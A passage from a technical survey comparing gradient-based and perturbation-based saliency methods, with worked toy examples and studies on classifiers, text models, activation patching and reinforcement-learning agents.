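| Saturation | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.02) | (1, 0.02) | (1, 0.02) |
| Redundancy | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the redundancy case, gradient-based and perturbation-based methods agree, but both are misleading. Adding a third term, 0.01c with c = 1, makes them more misleading. The gradient and the effects of removing each input alone are then both (0, 0, 0.01), so both maps rank c first and their overlap is the maximum of 1, although c supplies about 1% of the output. A high overlap is therefore weak evidence that either map is right.

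Redundancy can also make perturbation-based and gradient-based methods disagree. One example is f = max(a, b) + 0.5c at a = 1, b = 0.9 and c = 1. Many image networks contain layers that take a maximum like this. The gradient is (1, 0, 0.5), so it ranks a first. Removing a by setting it to 0 lowers the output by only 0.1, because b becomes the maximum, while removing c lowers it by 0.5, so perturbation ranks c first. The gradient gives the better ranking here, because removing a and b together lowers the output by 1, twice as much as removing c.

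An agent's memory can duplicate information that is on the screen. In a Pong frame with the ball approaching, the blur map of Greydanus and colleagues marked little besides the agent's own paddle. They attribute this to the deterministic motion of the ball and the opponent, which means the agent needs little from each new frame.

Gradient times input can overstate an input's effect as well as understate it. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, so removing x lowers it by 0.01. The gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 10.01, about a thousand times the output. Just below x = 10, both the removal score and gradient times input are zero, so gradient times input jumps by about 10 at the threshold even though the output barely changes.

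### How the blur score relates to the gradient

The blur score of Greydanus and colleagues is a close relative of the gradient, which makes it a good place to see why the two kinds of map look so different on the same frame. For one logit f, a frame x and a blurred version x′, the first-order approximation is

$$f(x') - f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x'_i - x_i)$$

The right-hand side multiplies each pixel's derivative by the amount the blur changes that pixel, and sums the results. If the network were linear over the range of the blur, a reviewer could compute every blur score from a single gradient, without running the network on any blurred frame. The blur map would still differ from the gradient map, because each blur score is a weighted sum of many pixels' derivatives.

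Suppose two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of +10 and −10, and the blur lowers both by 0.1. Their contributions cancel, so the blur score is zero, but both pixels are among the brightest in a map of absolute gradients. Suppose also that the ball covers nine pixels with a derivative of 1 each, and the blur lowers each by 0.5. The logit then falls by 4.5. The two neighbouring pixels rank first in the gradient map and the ball ranks first in the blur map, although both maps come from the same derivatives.

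The factor (x′_i − x_i) is zero in a uniform area because blurring leaves the area unchanged, so the blur score there is zero whatever the gradient is. Most of a Pong frame is plain background. The gradient at an empty background pixel measures how the network's output would change if that pixel became brighter, which might matter a lot if the network would take the bright spot for a ball. A blur map can't show this, just as removing chess pieces can't show the importance of an empty square. This limitation matters little to a reviewer who wants to know what the agent is using in this frame, but it matters more to one who wants to know what the agent would react to.

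The blur is limited to more realistic changes, which is a reason to prefer its score for some questions. This doesn't make the gradient wrong about the changes it covers.

### When the two families converge

The cases so far compare tiny changes with removal, but a perturbation method that uses small random noise instead can produce the same map as a gradient method. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved this for SmoothGrad and C-LIME ("continuous LIME"), their version of LIME.

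Instead of hiding segments of the image, C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to every input number, runs the network on each noisy copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares. It drops LIME's distance weights and its penalty for complexity. If C-LIME and SmoothGrad use noise with the same variance σ², then with enough samples both give input i the score

$$\phi_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(f(a),\, a_i\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

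where a is a noisy copy of the input. The right-hand side is the familiar formula for the slope of a regression line, so it is no surprise that C-LIME produces it. For SmoothGrad, the proof relies on Stein's lemma, which says that for Gaussian noise, the covariance between an input and a function of it equals the variance times the function's average derivative. For example, if f = a² and the noise is centred on a = 3, the average derivative is 6. The covariance of a and a² is 6σ², so the regression slope is also 6.

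The theorem holds for the average of signed gradients. It doesn't extend to maps that average absolute values.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the result on small networks with two layers of ten units. They trained these on simulated data and on two real tasks, predicting bankruptcies of Polish companies from 15 features and online purchases from 11. The two sets of scores grew closer as the number of noisy copies increased, and were nearly equal at about 100 copies. That number is unlikely to be enough for images. A linear fit to a Pong frame has 6,400 coefficients, so C-LIME needs more than 6,400 noisy copies before the fit has a unique solution, while SmoothGrad has no such minimum.

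The result shows that how a method computes its scores is separate from which altered inputs it uses, a distinction the family names obscure. C-LIME is a perturbation method, but on the saturation case with noise of standard deviation 0.5 it would give a score of practically zero, just as the gradient does, because none of its samples would get near the sloping part.

### Eight methods as linear approximations

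*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this idea to eight methods and shows that each fits a linear model to the network near one input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which the fit has to be good, and in whether the linear model has to match the network's outputs or its gradients.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
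|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Occlusion | One part set to zero | Change in output |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Random sets of parts set to zero, with different weights | Outputs |

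On a linear function, the methods that add noise recover the weights, (5, 1) in the linear case above. The methods that scale the input or set parts of it to zero recover the weights times the input, (0.5, 2). The first group includes C-LIME and the plain gradient, and the second includes gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP. Each group therefore contains both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods.

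Han and colleagues found the same grouping in a trained network. They compared the methods' scores on 100 test points, using a network with three hidden layers that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. SmoothGrad and plain gradients formed one cluster, and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed the other. This was tabular data, and the grouping may differ for images because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated and a deep image network is further from linear.

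They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. If a linear explanation fits the network well in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

In the saturation case, each method gives a linear model that is accurate for the changes it was fitted to but can be wrong about others. Near a = 3, the gradient gives the model 1 + 0.2b, which predicts small changes exactly. But for a = 0 and b = 0.1, it predicts 1.02 when the true output is 0.02. The removal scores correspond to the model a/3 + 0.2b, which is exact at a = 3 and at a = 0. But if a falls from 3 to 2.9, this model predicts a drop of 0.033 when the true output does not change.

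The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Its proof finds the input on which an explanation does worst and builds a neighbourhood that contains it, but nobody may care about that input. An experiment by Han and colleagues is more telling. They altered the features that each method had ranked lowest, which should change the output only slightly if the map is good. Which methods did best depended on how they altered the features. Occlusion and the other methods in its cluster did best when they set the features to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added noise.

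For continuous data such as pixels, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the weights of a linear model, which favours SmoothGrad and plain gradients over occlusion. This is disputable because, in the linear case, someone who asks how much each input contributed to this output wants (0.5, 2), and the weights alone would mislead them. The recommendation rests on the assumption that an explanation should describe the function rather than the contributions to one output.

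Han and colleagues also exclude three common maps (Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation) and any map of absolute gradients from the framework, because a map without signs cannot recover a negative weight. The same reasoning excludes the squared blur score.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a user learns about a function from an explanation of it, and reaches a related conclusion. Common explanations are uninformative if the user can make only weak assumptions about the function, or none, but become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust. For instance, a user can infer little about the function's output at *a* = 0 from a zero gradient with respect to *a*, unless they already know that the function is close to linear.

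### Why gradients exaggerate small ripples

Networks can also contain many small ripples, which affect gradients far more than removal scores. For example, the ripple in f = a + 0.01 sin(1000a) never moves the output by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −10 and +10. The derivative of f is about 6.6 at a = 1 and about −8.9 at a = 1.002, while the effect of removing a is about 1.01 at the first point and 1.00 at the second.

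*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) generalizes this by describing the network's output as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Differentiating a wave multiplies it by its frequency, so gradients act as a high-pass filter, amplifying fast waves relative to slow ones. Averaging over random perturbations of the input acts as a low-pass filter, smoothing the fast waves away. In the example above, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 reduces the swing in the slope from 10 to about 6, and a standard deviation of 0.005 nearly eliminates it.

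SmoothGrad applies both filters, so it emphasises a band of frequencies in between. For the version that averages squared gradients, the weight on frequency ω is proportional to

$$\omega^2\, e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

This weight is highest at ω = 1/(2√2 πσ), so doubling the noise level σ halves the frequency with the most weight. Two SmoothGrad maps with different noise levels therefore reflect different features of the same function, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that changing the noise level can make the scores contradict each other. These differences arise even when both maps are gradient-based.

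"High frequency" here means that the output changes quickly as a single pixel gets brighter or darker. It doesn't refer to edges or textures across the image, so the account doesn't predict that gradient maps will mark edges. It does help explain why the maps look speckled, since a pixel's derivative may depend mostly on where its current brightness falls on a ripple. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the problem grows with depth, until the gradients of very deep networks resemble white noise.

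The theorem about perturbation also covers less than its wording suggests. Mehrpanah and colleagues use "perturbation" to mean noise that a method averages over, mostly within gradient methods, and do not analyse the removal of whole objects. Removal is insensitive to ripples simply because it compares two outputs, and a ripple of height 0.01 can change their difference by at most 0.02, however fast it oscillates.

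### Is disagreement evidence about the network?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that plain saliency and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, "so it would be strange if they agreed". More generally, it argues that disagreement between two methods "reflects the choices, not the model" unless the methods share the same baseline and the other choices that define them.

The linear case supports this, because the rankings there are opposite even though the function has no hidden complexity. The whole difference comes from whether the score includes the input's value, so the zero overlap is not a sign that the network is doing something odd. Perturbation suits a reviewer who suspects that a policy depends on hint pixels, since it measures what happens when those pixels are gone, while the gradient suits a reviewer who worries that someone could steer the policy by slightly altering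 the screen.

Different quantities often agree, so the first claim goes too far. If a and b both equal 1 in the linear case, the gradient and the removal scores are both (5, 1). In a top-k comparison, the two methods agree if the same parts score highest, even when the scores differ. How often the two families agree in trained networks has to be measured.

The second claim also fails as a general rule. Gradient times input and removal to zero are different methods, but they agree exactly on every linear function. Where they disagree about a part, the network's slope must change somewhere between the part's actual value and zero. In the saturation case, the gap of 1 for input a comes from the change in the slope of min(a, 1) at a = 1. If a reviewer always compares these two methods, the amount of disagreement depends on the network and the input, so it gives information about both.

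*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for methods that remove features. One such method measures a feature's effect with all other features absent, and another with all of them present. If both use the same rule for filling in absent features, any difference between their scores comes entirely from interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more features together. In the redundancy case, feature a adds 1 when b is absent and 0 when b is present. This difference shows that a and b are redundant, which neither the gradient nor the single removals could show.

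If the two methods treat interactions alike but fill in absent features differently, they mark different regions because the features depend on each other. For example, one method might draw the missing values independently while the other draws values that fit the features still present.

Herbinger and colleagues then divide the data into regions where the explanations agree. In one of their examples, the model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The effect of x₁ averages to zero over x₂, but it is 3x₁ when x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ when x₂ is −1. Splitting the data by x₂ removes the disagreement and shows that it came from the interaction between the two features. Their theorems do not cover gradients, but the same reasoning applies to comparing gradient times input with removal.

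A disagreement can come from the choice of methods, from the network, or from both, and a reviewer can often find out which. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes checking that the outputs, units and baselines match before treating a disagreement as substantive. For a plain gradient and a removal map, the reviewer can then multiply the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the result matches the removal map, as in the linear case, the disagreement was only a matter of scale. If it doesn't, the network is nonlinear between the input and the baseline. The cause may be saturation or an erratic response to a frame with a part missing, and the reviewer cannot tell which from the two maps alone.

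## How much do the maps differ on classifiers and language models?

The small functions above show that gradient-based and perturbation-based rankings can be opposite, identical or anything in between. To find out what is typical, researchers compute both maps for many inputs to a trained network and compare them. The results depend heavily on the measure used, so it helps to know what two unrelated maps would score under the same measure.

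### Chance levels, smooth maps and resolution

Two random top-k sets from d parts share, on average, a fraction k/d of their members. For the top 5% of a 6,400-pixel frame, that is the 16 of 320 pixels (0.05) mentioned earlier, with a standard deviation of about 4 pixels. If the pixels' scores vary independently, an overlap of 0.15, or 48 pixels, is far above chance, even though it looks low.

In smooth maps, the top pixels cluster together. Suppose the top 320 pixels of each map form five square patches of 64 pixels, out of 100 possible patches. The expected overlap between two random maps is still 0.05, the same as for scattered pixels, but the maps share no pixels 77% of the time and at least a fifth of their pixels the other 23%. An overlap of 0 or 0.2 on a single frame is therefore unremarkable for smooth maps, and only an average over many frames is informative.

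Tendencies that both methods share can raise the overlap. For example, photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so both methods may favor the center. If both mark pixels only in the central quarter of a frame, random picks from that quarter overlap by 0.2 rather than 0.05. A simple control is to compare the gradient map of one image with the perturbation map of another, which measures the overlap that doesn't depend on the particular image.

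Differences in resolution lower the overlap. Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, compared occlusion, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM on images of natural features. They warn that Grad-CAM-type maps can misplace objects because of their coarse resolution. The overlap can be low even when both maps mark only pixels on the object. Suppose an object covers 20% of a photograph, Grad-CAM's top 5% of pixels form a compact block inside it, and the plain gradient's top 5% are scattered evenly across it. The overlap is then 0.25.

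Rank correlation compares the order of all the parts rather than just the top ones. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It can contradict the overlap completely:

- If two maps of 6,400 pixels have the same top 5% in the same order, and order the rest at random, their overlap is 1 but their rank correlation is only about 0.14.
- If two maps are identical except that the top 5% and the next 5% trade places, their overlap is 0 but their rank correlation is 0.998.

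For a reviewer who will look only at the brightest regions, the overlap between those regions in the two maps is a more useful measure than rank correlation over pixels, which mostly reflects the order of pixels that neither map highlights.

Sign agreement is the share of the top k features that appear in both maps with the same sign. If signs are random, the sign agreement expected by chance is half the overlap expected by chance. The measure is meaningless for methods that discard signs, such as Grad-CAM and the squared blur score.

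### Six methods on the same predictions

Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; final journal version 2024). They interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten features and cared about which features appeared, their order and their signs. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared.

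The researchers turned these answers into six metrics and applied them to two perturbation methods (LIME and KernelSHAP) and four gradient methods (the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). These six methods form 15 pairs, eight of which combine a perturbation method with a gradient method.

The datasets were two tables of personal data, a collection of news texts and a set of photographs. One table, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features such as age and number of prior crimes, and the models predict whether a commercial tool rates each defendant as high-risk. The other describes credit applicants in Germany. The models trained on these tables ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with four hidden layers.

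For the neural network on COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of the seven features. The chance levels in this table follow from the definitions, assuming random ranks and signs.

| Metric | What it measures | Chance level, top 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (overlap) | Features in both top sets | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Same feature at the same rank | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both top sets with the same sign | 0.36 |
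| Signed rank agreement | Same feature, rank and sign | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full order | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.50 |

Any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6 here. Krishna and colleagues observe that methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other metrics, but random rankings would produce the same pattern. They also count any score below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement on five of the metrics. That threshold is barely above chance for feature agreement but ten times the chance level for signed rank agreement.

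They also report that 14 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. With seven features, the rank correlation of two random orders has a standard deviation of about 0.41, so some negative correlations are expected even between methods that agree fairly well on average.

The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Agreement between these two pairs was consistently weaker, even though all four methods are gradient-based. This matches the two clusters that Han and colleagues found, one of which contains integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME. On tabular data, whether a score includes the input's value therefore seems to affect agreement more than whether the method is gradient-based or perturbation-based.

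Disagreement was about as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, or stronger. It was sometimes stronger on the credit data, which have more features. Having more features lowers the agreement expected by chance on most metrics, which may explain part of the difference between datasets.

For photographs, Krishna and colleagues compared methods only within each family. Using ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, they ran LIME and KernelSHAP on annotated segments of each image and the gradient methods on pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. Ranking a few large segments is much easier than ranking tens of thousands of pixels, so these results don't show that perturbation methods are more consistent. The correlation of 0.001 also doesn't show that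 the two gradient maps mark different objects.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting maps

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the two options, people chose it 66.7% of the time, while they chose gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. In 38% of cases, people answered "it depends".

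The participants' reasons rarely concerned the model. About a third of the reasons were based on a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third on how well the result matched the participant's intuition. About 23% said LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. One participant distrusted gradients for a more relevant reason, seeing "no reason to believe the gradient holds anywhere other than very locally".

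Of the 14 survey participants who had met such disagreements in their daily work, 12 (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five described no way of resolving the disagreements. The other two used a measure of faithfulness. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but it suggests that a reviewer who receives two conflicting maps has no standard procedure to follow.

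Choosing a map by intuition is especially risky for oversight. A reviewer who expects a policy to depend on the ball will prefer the map that marks the ball, and may discard the one that would have revealed a shortcut.

Later researchers tried to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, alongside accuracy, so that a developer can control how much the methods disagree. A reviewer then has fewer differences to reconcile, but agreement is weaker evidence that the maps are right. Two maps of such a network may agree because training rewarded agreement, and both can still be wrong, as in the redundancy case above.

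*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls disagreement between methods mathematically unavoidable, but the proof it cites does not establish this. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no single attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Two methods that fail the same requirement can still produce the same map.

### Disagreement within the perturbation family

A difference between perturbation-based and gradient-based maps is interesting only if it is larger than the difference between two versions of the same method. Two studies of perturbation methods show how much versions of the same method can differ.

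Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested the random-mask method RISE. They ran it three times per photograph with the same settings and 32,768 new masks each time, about four times the number its inventors used. The three maps were close enough to count as the same for only 389 of 1,000 photographs. The researchers chose the cut-off by looking at the maps and the distribution of distances between them, so the exact count is somewhat arbitrary.

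In one photograph of several goldfish, the maps settled when each mask left a tenth of the image visible, but not when it left half visible. Brunke and colleagues suggest that with half the image visible, at least one goldfish almost always remained in view, and this redundancy kept the classifier's score high whatever the mask hid.

They also varied the baseline among images that are supposed to be neutral: black, grey, white, a heavily blurred copy, and the colour that becomes zero after the network's preprocessing. For one photograph of a bird, RISE highlighted the left wing with one baseline and the feet with another. Changing the baseline could also reverse whether RISE or Grad-CAM did better in a test that covers the highest-ranked pixels first. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that large changes happen but not how often.

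Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, varied the settings more systematically. Their network finds flooded areas in satellite radar images of 512 by 512 pixels. They altered one patch at a time and recorded how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the area that the network had marked as water. They compared patches 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, square patches and irregular segments, and five ways of filling the altered patch:

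- the darkest value in the image channel
- the average value of land
- a constant drawn at random from the patch's surroundings
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in shuffled order

The choice of fill could reverse the signs in a map. In one group of scenes with wide rivers, filling patches with the land average gave water positive scores and land negative ones, so the network appeared to use water as evidence, while land appeared to interfere. Shuffling the pixels instead reversed these signs. Both results are valid because the two fills remove different information. The land average removes the dark signal of water, whereas shuffling keeps the brightness but destroys the arrangement of the pixels, which matters most along shorelines.

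Filling patches with the darkest value gave mostly positive scores everywhere, and land usually scored higher than water. Calm water appears dark in radar images, so this fill makes a patch of land resemble water. When Schlegel and Hänsch removed the regions that these maps ranked highest, the network's predictions barely changed at first, which suggests the maps failed to identify what the network relied on.

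The land average, the random local constant and the patch from another image gave similar maps on average, because most of the pixels they draw on are land. The size of the patch did matter, since a large square over a narrow river mixes water and land in a single score. Schlegel and Hänsch also cite a 2025 study by Pihlgren and Främling, which found that how an image was divided into segments affected explanation quality more than the choice of perturbation method.

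Neither of these studies gives an average overlap that can be compared with the overlap between families. They do suggest a baseline that a reviewer can measure by running the perturbation method twice with different random masks, and again with a different fill, and computing the overlap between those maps. If two runs of RISE overlap by only 0.6, an overlap of 0.5 between RISE and a gradient map does not indicate a deep difference between the families.

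### Gradient-based maps that match occlusion

Some gradient-based maps resemble occlusion maps closely enough that researchers have used them as a replacement. *Beyond Occlusion* (Krebs, Obdržálek et al., 2025) studies a network that detects prostate cancer in scanned tissue. Pathologists had found its occlusion maps useful, but mapping one slide took about 27 minutes. The researchers looked for a faster method among HiResCAM, GradCAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each grid cell separately), the older CAM method and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

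Each map was scored by how much of its saliency fell within the regions that occlusion had marked. HiResCAM scored consistently high, GradCAM++ scored higher than CAM, and relevance propagation did less well. HiResCAM took about 2 minutes per slide, cutting the time for all 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours.

This metric is more lenient than overlap, because a map that marks only a corner of the right region still gets a full score. Its chance level is the share of the image that the region covers. The HiResCAM and CAM maps also differed in practice. A pathologist who reviewed them found that both picked up the patterns of cancer, but that HiResCAM was more sensitive to two of the patterns, which led to many more false positives.

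The network's design probably helps the maps agree. After the last convolutional layer, it only takes the maximum of each feature map and adds these maxima with fixed weights. HiResCAM multiplies gradients by activations at that layer, and because so little happens afterwards, the products are close to actual contributions to the score. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks with many nonlinear layers after the one where the gradients are taken. Even in this network the two methods can disagree, because occluding one of two redundant pieces of evidence can leave the maximum unchanged, as in the max(a, b) example above.

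*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) directly measures how much pairs of maps differ, both within and across the two families. The study applied five kinds of map to three networks that detect breast cancer cells in small images of lymph nodes. Two were gradient-based (Grad-CAM and GradCAM++), and two were versions of LIME, one using a regular grid of squares and the other averaging over three ways of segmenting the image. The fifth was a form of SHAP that propagates scores back through the layers, so it doesn't fit neatly into either family.

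An automatic threshold turned each map into a set of marked pixels, and the Dice coefficient measured how far two sets A and B coincide:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

When the two sets are the same size, this equals the overlap. Of the ten pairwise values, the highest was 0.71, between GradCAM++ and the averaged LIME, and the lowest was 0.52, between Grad-CAM and the grid version of LIME. Both pairs cross the families, so the values for the two pairs within a family lie between these. In this study, the choice of version mattered at least as much as the choice of family.

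The Dice values do not support the claim that the tools "cannot agree on what matters most", which Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) made when reporting these results. The conflict in the study is mostly about which method is best. GradCAM++ came closest to pathologists' annotations, while the network's confidence fell fastest when the pixels marked by SHAP were removed. Two methods can come first on different tests and still mark much the same tissue.

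The Dice values also do not establish that the maps are right, although Costa da Silva takes the convergence as a sign that they show what the networks use. Two maps that each marked a random 40% of an image would have a Dice of about 0.4. The label of each image depends only on whether there is cancer in its central ninth, and any two methods that favour the centre will agree with each other.

One difference did match the split between perturbation-based and gradient-based methods. When tumour filled the entire image, LIME's scores were low everywhere, while GradCAM++ and SHAP still gave high ones. Redundancy seems to be the cause again. Costa da Silva attributes the difference to the other methods' access to the network's internals, but plain gradients have that access too and can still miss redundant evidence.

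### Words and tokens

The evidence of a gap between the families is clearer for text. Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, to sort news texts into four topics. They scored every word in 7,600 test texts with all six methods, using 500 random masks per text for LIME and KernelSHAP. They then compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text, so two random sets of 11 words would overlap by about 0.25.

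The gradient methods agreed with each other more than the other methods did. The plain gradient and gradient times input, for example, had an overlap of 0.61. LIME's rank correlation with the other five methods averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.113. Both averages include the correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP. Unless that correlation is negative, the eight pairs of a perturbation method and a gradient method average at most 0.24.

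That is a weak correlation, lower than those among the gradient methods. However, KernelSHAP's low average may be largely due to sampling noise, because a text of 44 words has about 18 trillion possible masks and only 500 were used. Krishna and colleagues did find, though, that using more made little difference.

With text, users of both families also have to make additional choices. A language model first converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient therefore has one value for each number in the embedding, and the user has to combine these values into one score per token. If a token's embedding is (2, −1) and its gradient is (1, 2), the length of the gradient is 2.24, which may rank the token near the top. Gradient times input, summed over the two numbers, is zero, which ranks the same token at the bottom.

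Removing a token is also ambiguous, because a user can delete it, which shifts all later tokens, or replace it with a zero embedding, a special mask token or another word. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "film" leaves an ungrammatical one, and the output may change for that reason alone.

Slightly brightening a pixel produces another possible pixel, but slightly changing a token's embedding usually produces a vector that matches no word. Token gradients therefore describe how the model would react to inputs that no text could produce. This makes removal scores easier to interpret for a reviewer who wants to know whether the model would have given the same answer without a certain word. Removal scores can still miss a word's influence, because a name that appears twice in a prompt can get a low score in both places.

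An LSTM that chooses between four topics is also far simpler than a current language model, which predicts the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands. The figures from Krishna and colleagues show that the maps can differ widely on text, but they do not measure how much the maps differ for current language models.

### Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Researchers who study language models make the same comparison inside the network. They ask which components affect the output, such as the attention heads that move information between tokens, rather than which tokens do. Activation patching is a perturbation method that uses another realistic prompt as its baseline. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which of two people is named. They then rerun the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the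 second, and record how much the output changes.

Testing every component this way is expensive. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, so it needs 1,024 forward passes for a single pair of prompts, and more if the researcher tests each token position separately. Attribution patching replaces these passes with a linear estimate. If n is a component's activation on the first prompt and n′ its activation on the second, the estimated effect on the output f is

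$$\Delta f \approx (n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial n}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all components at once. The formula is the same first-order approximation that links the blur score to the gradient, with activations in place of pixels. Here the two methods are meant to measure the same quantity, so any difference between their results is an error in the gradient method.

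Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, found two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation in attention. A head divides its attention between tokens with a softmax, which is nearly flat when one token gets almost all the attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and patching changes the difference between their scores from 10 to −10. Its attention to the first token falls from almost 1 to almost 0, but attribution patching's linear approximation estimates a fall of only 0.0009, too small by a factor of about 1,100.

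The other reason is that a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs and nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. An error of 0.1 that puts the indirect effect at −1.0 makes the estimated total zero, and the component disappears from the ranking.

Their improved method, AtP\*, has a fix for each. It calculates the changed attention exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the later steps. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the results. If a component's effects cancel in the full calculation, blocking one of the paths is likely to reveal them. The original attribution patching did better than the other fast approximations they tested, and AtP\* improved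 on it.

Other fixes borrow from saliency methods for inputs. To find the connections a model uses for a task, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, averaged gradients at points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. The connections found this way reproduced the model's behaviour better than those found with a single gradient, though both sets overlapped heavily with sets that earlier researchers had found by patching. A set can therefore overlap heavily with the patching results and still lack a few components that the model needs.

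*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. In the test task, the model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, which process each token separately, the correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.006. With the new coefficients, it was 0.956. The plain gradient estimates were therefore almost uncorrelated with the effects measured by activation patching, even though both methods used the same model, prompts and output.

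## Do the maps differ on reinforcement learning policies?

Researchers have measured how perturbation-based and gradient-based maps differ less often on policies than on classifiers and language models. Most of those who ran both methods on the same agent compared the maps by eye. In one study of two Breakout agents, the two kinds of map marked different parts of the screen, and hiding either part could ruin the agent's play. In another study of Breakout agents, both kinds of map put most of their saliency on the same object, the wall of bricks. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from the different units in which the two studies counted saliency.

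### Comparisons by eye

Greydanus and colleagues showed a gradient map and a blur map of the same Atari agent side by side, for both the actor and the critic. They criticized the gradient map mainly for being hard to read. They didn't measure how much the maps overlapped, for example by counting the highest-scoring pixels that both maps shared.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* similarly compared Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with occlusion, the researchers' preferred method, on agents controlling two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco. Each agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and had to move the arm's tip to a red ball. Some agents also received the positions and speeds of the joints.

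The first occlusion maps used the blur of Greydanus and colleagues, but some agents responded to the blurred spot as if it were the target. The map then marked places where the blur had added something rather than removed it. Filling the spot from an average of many frames solved the problem, because the average shows roughly what usually appears there. The same average image also gave better integrated gradients than a black baseline. Changing the baseline therefore altered both the perturbation-based and the gradient-based maps on these policies.

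The occlusion maps also failed to predict how the agents would behave. The researchers placed a red cube near the red ball as a distractor. The map was bright on the cube for one Jaco agent and nearly blank there for another, yet the success rates for these two kinds of agent fell from 99.5% to 27% and 26%. The preferred map can therefore be easy to read but miss a serious weakness.

Two gradient-based maps can also mark different objects for the same policy. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) applied six gradient-based methods to agents playing Breakout and Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player rescues divers before the oxygen runs out. They ran every method on the same game state and judged the maps by eye.

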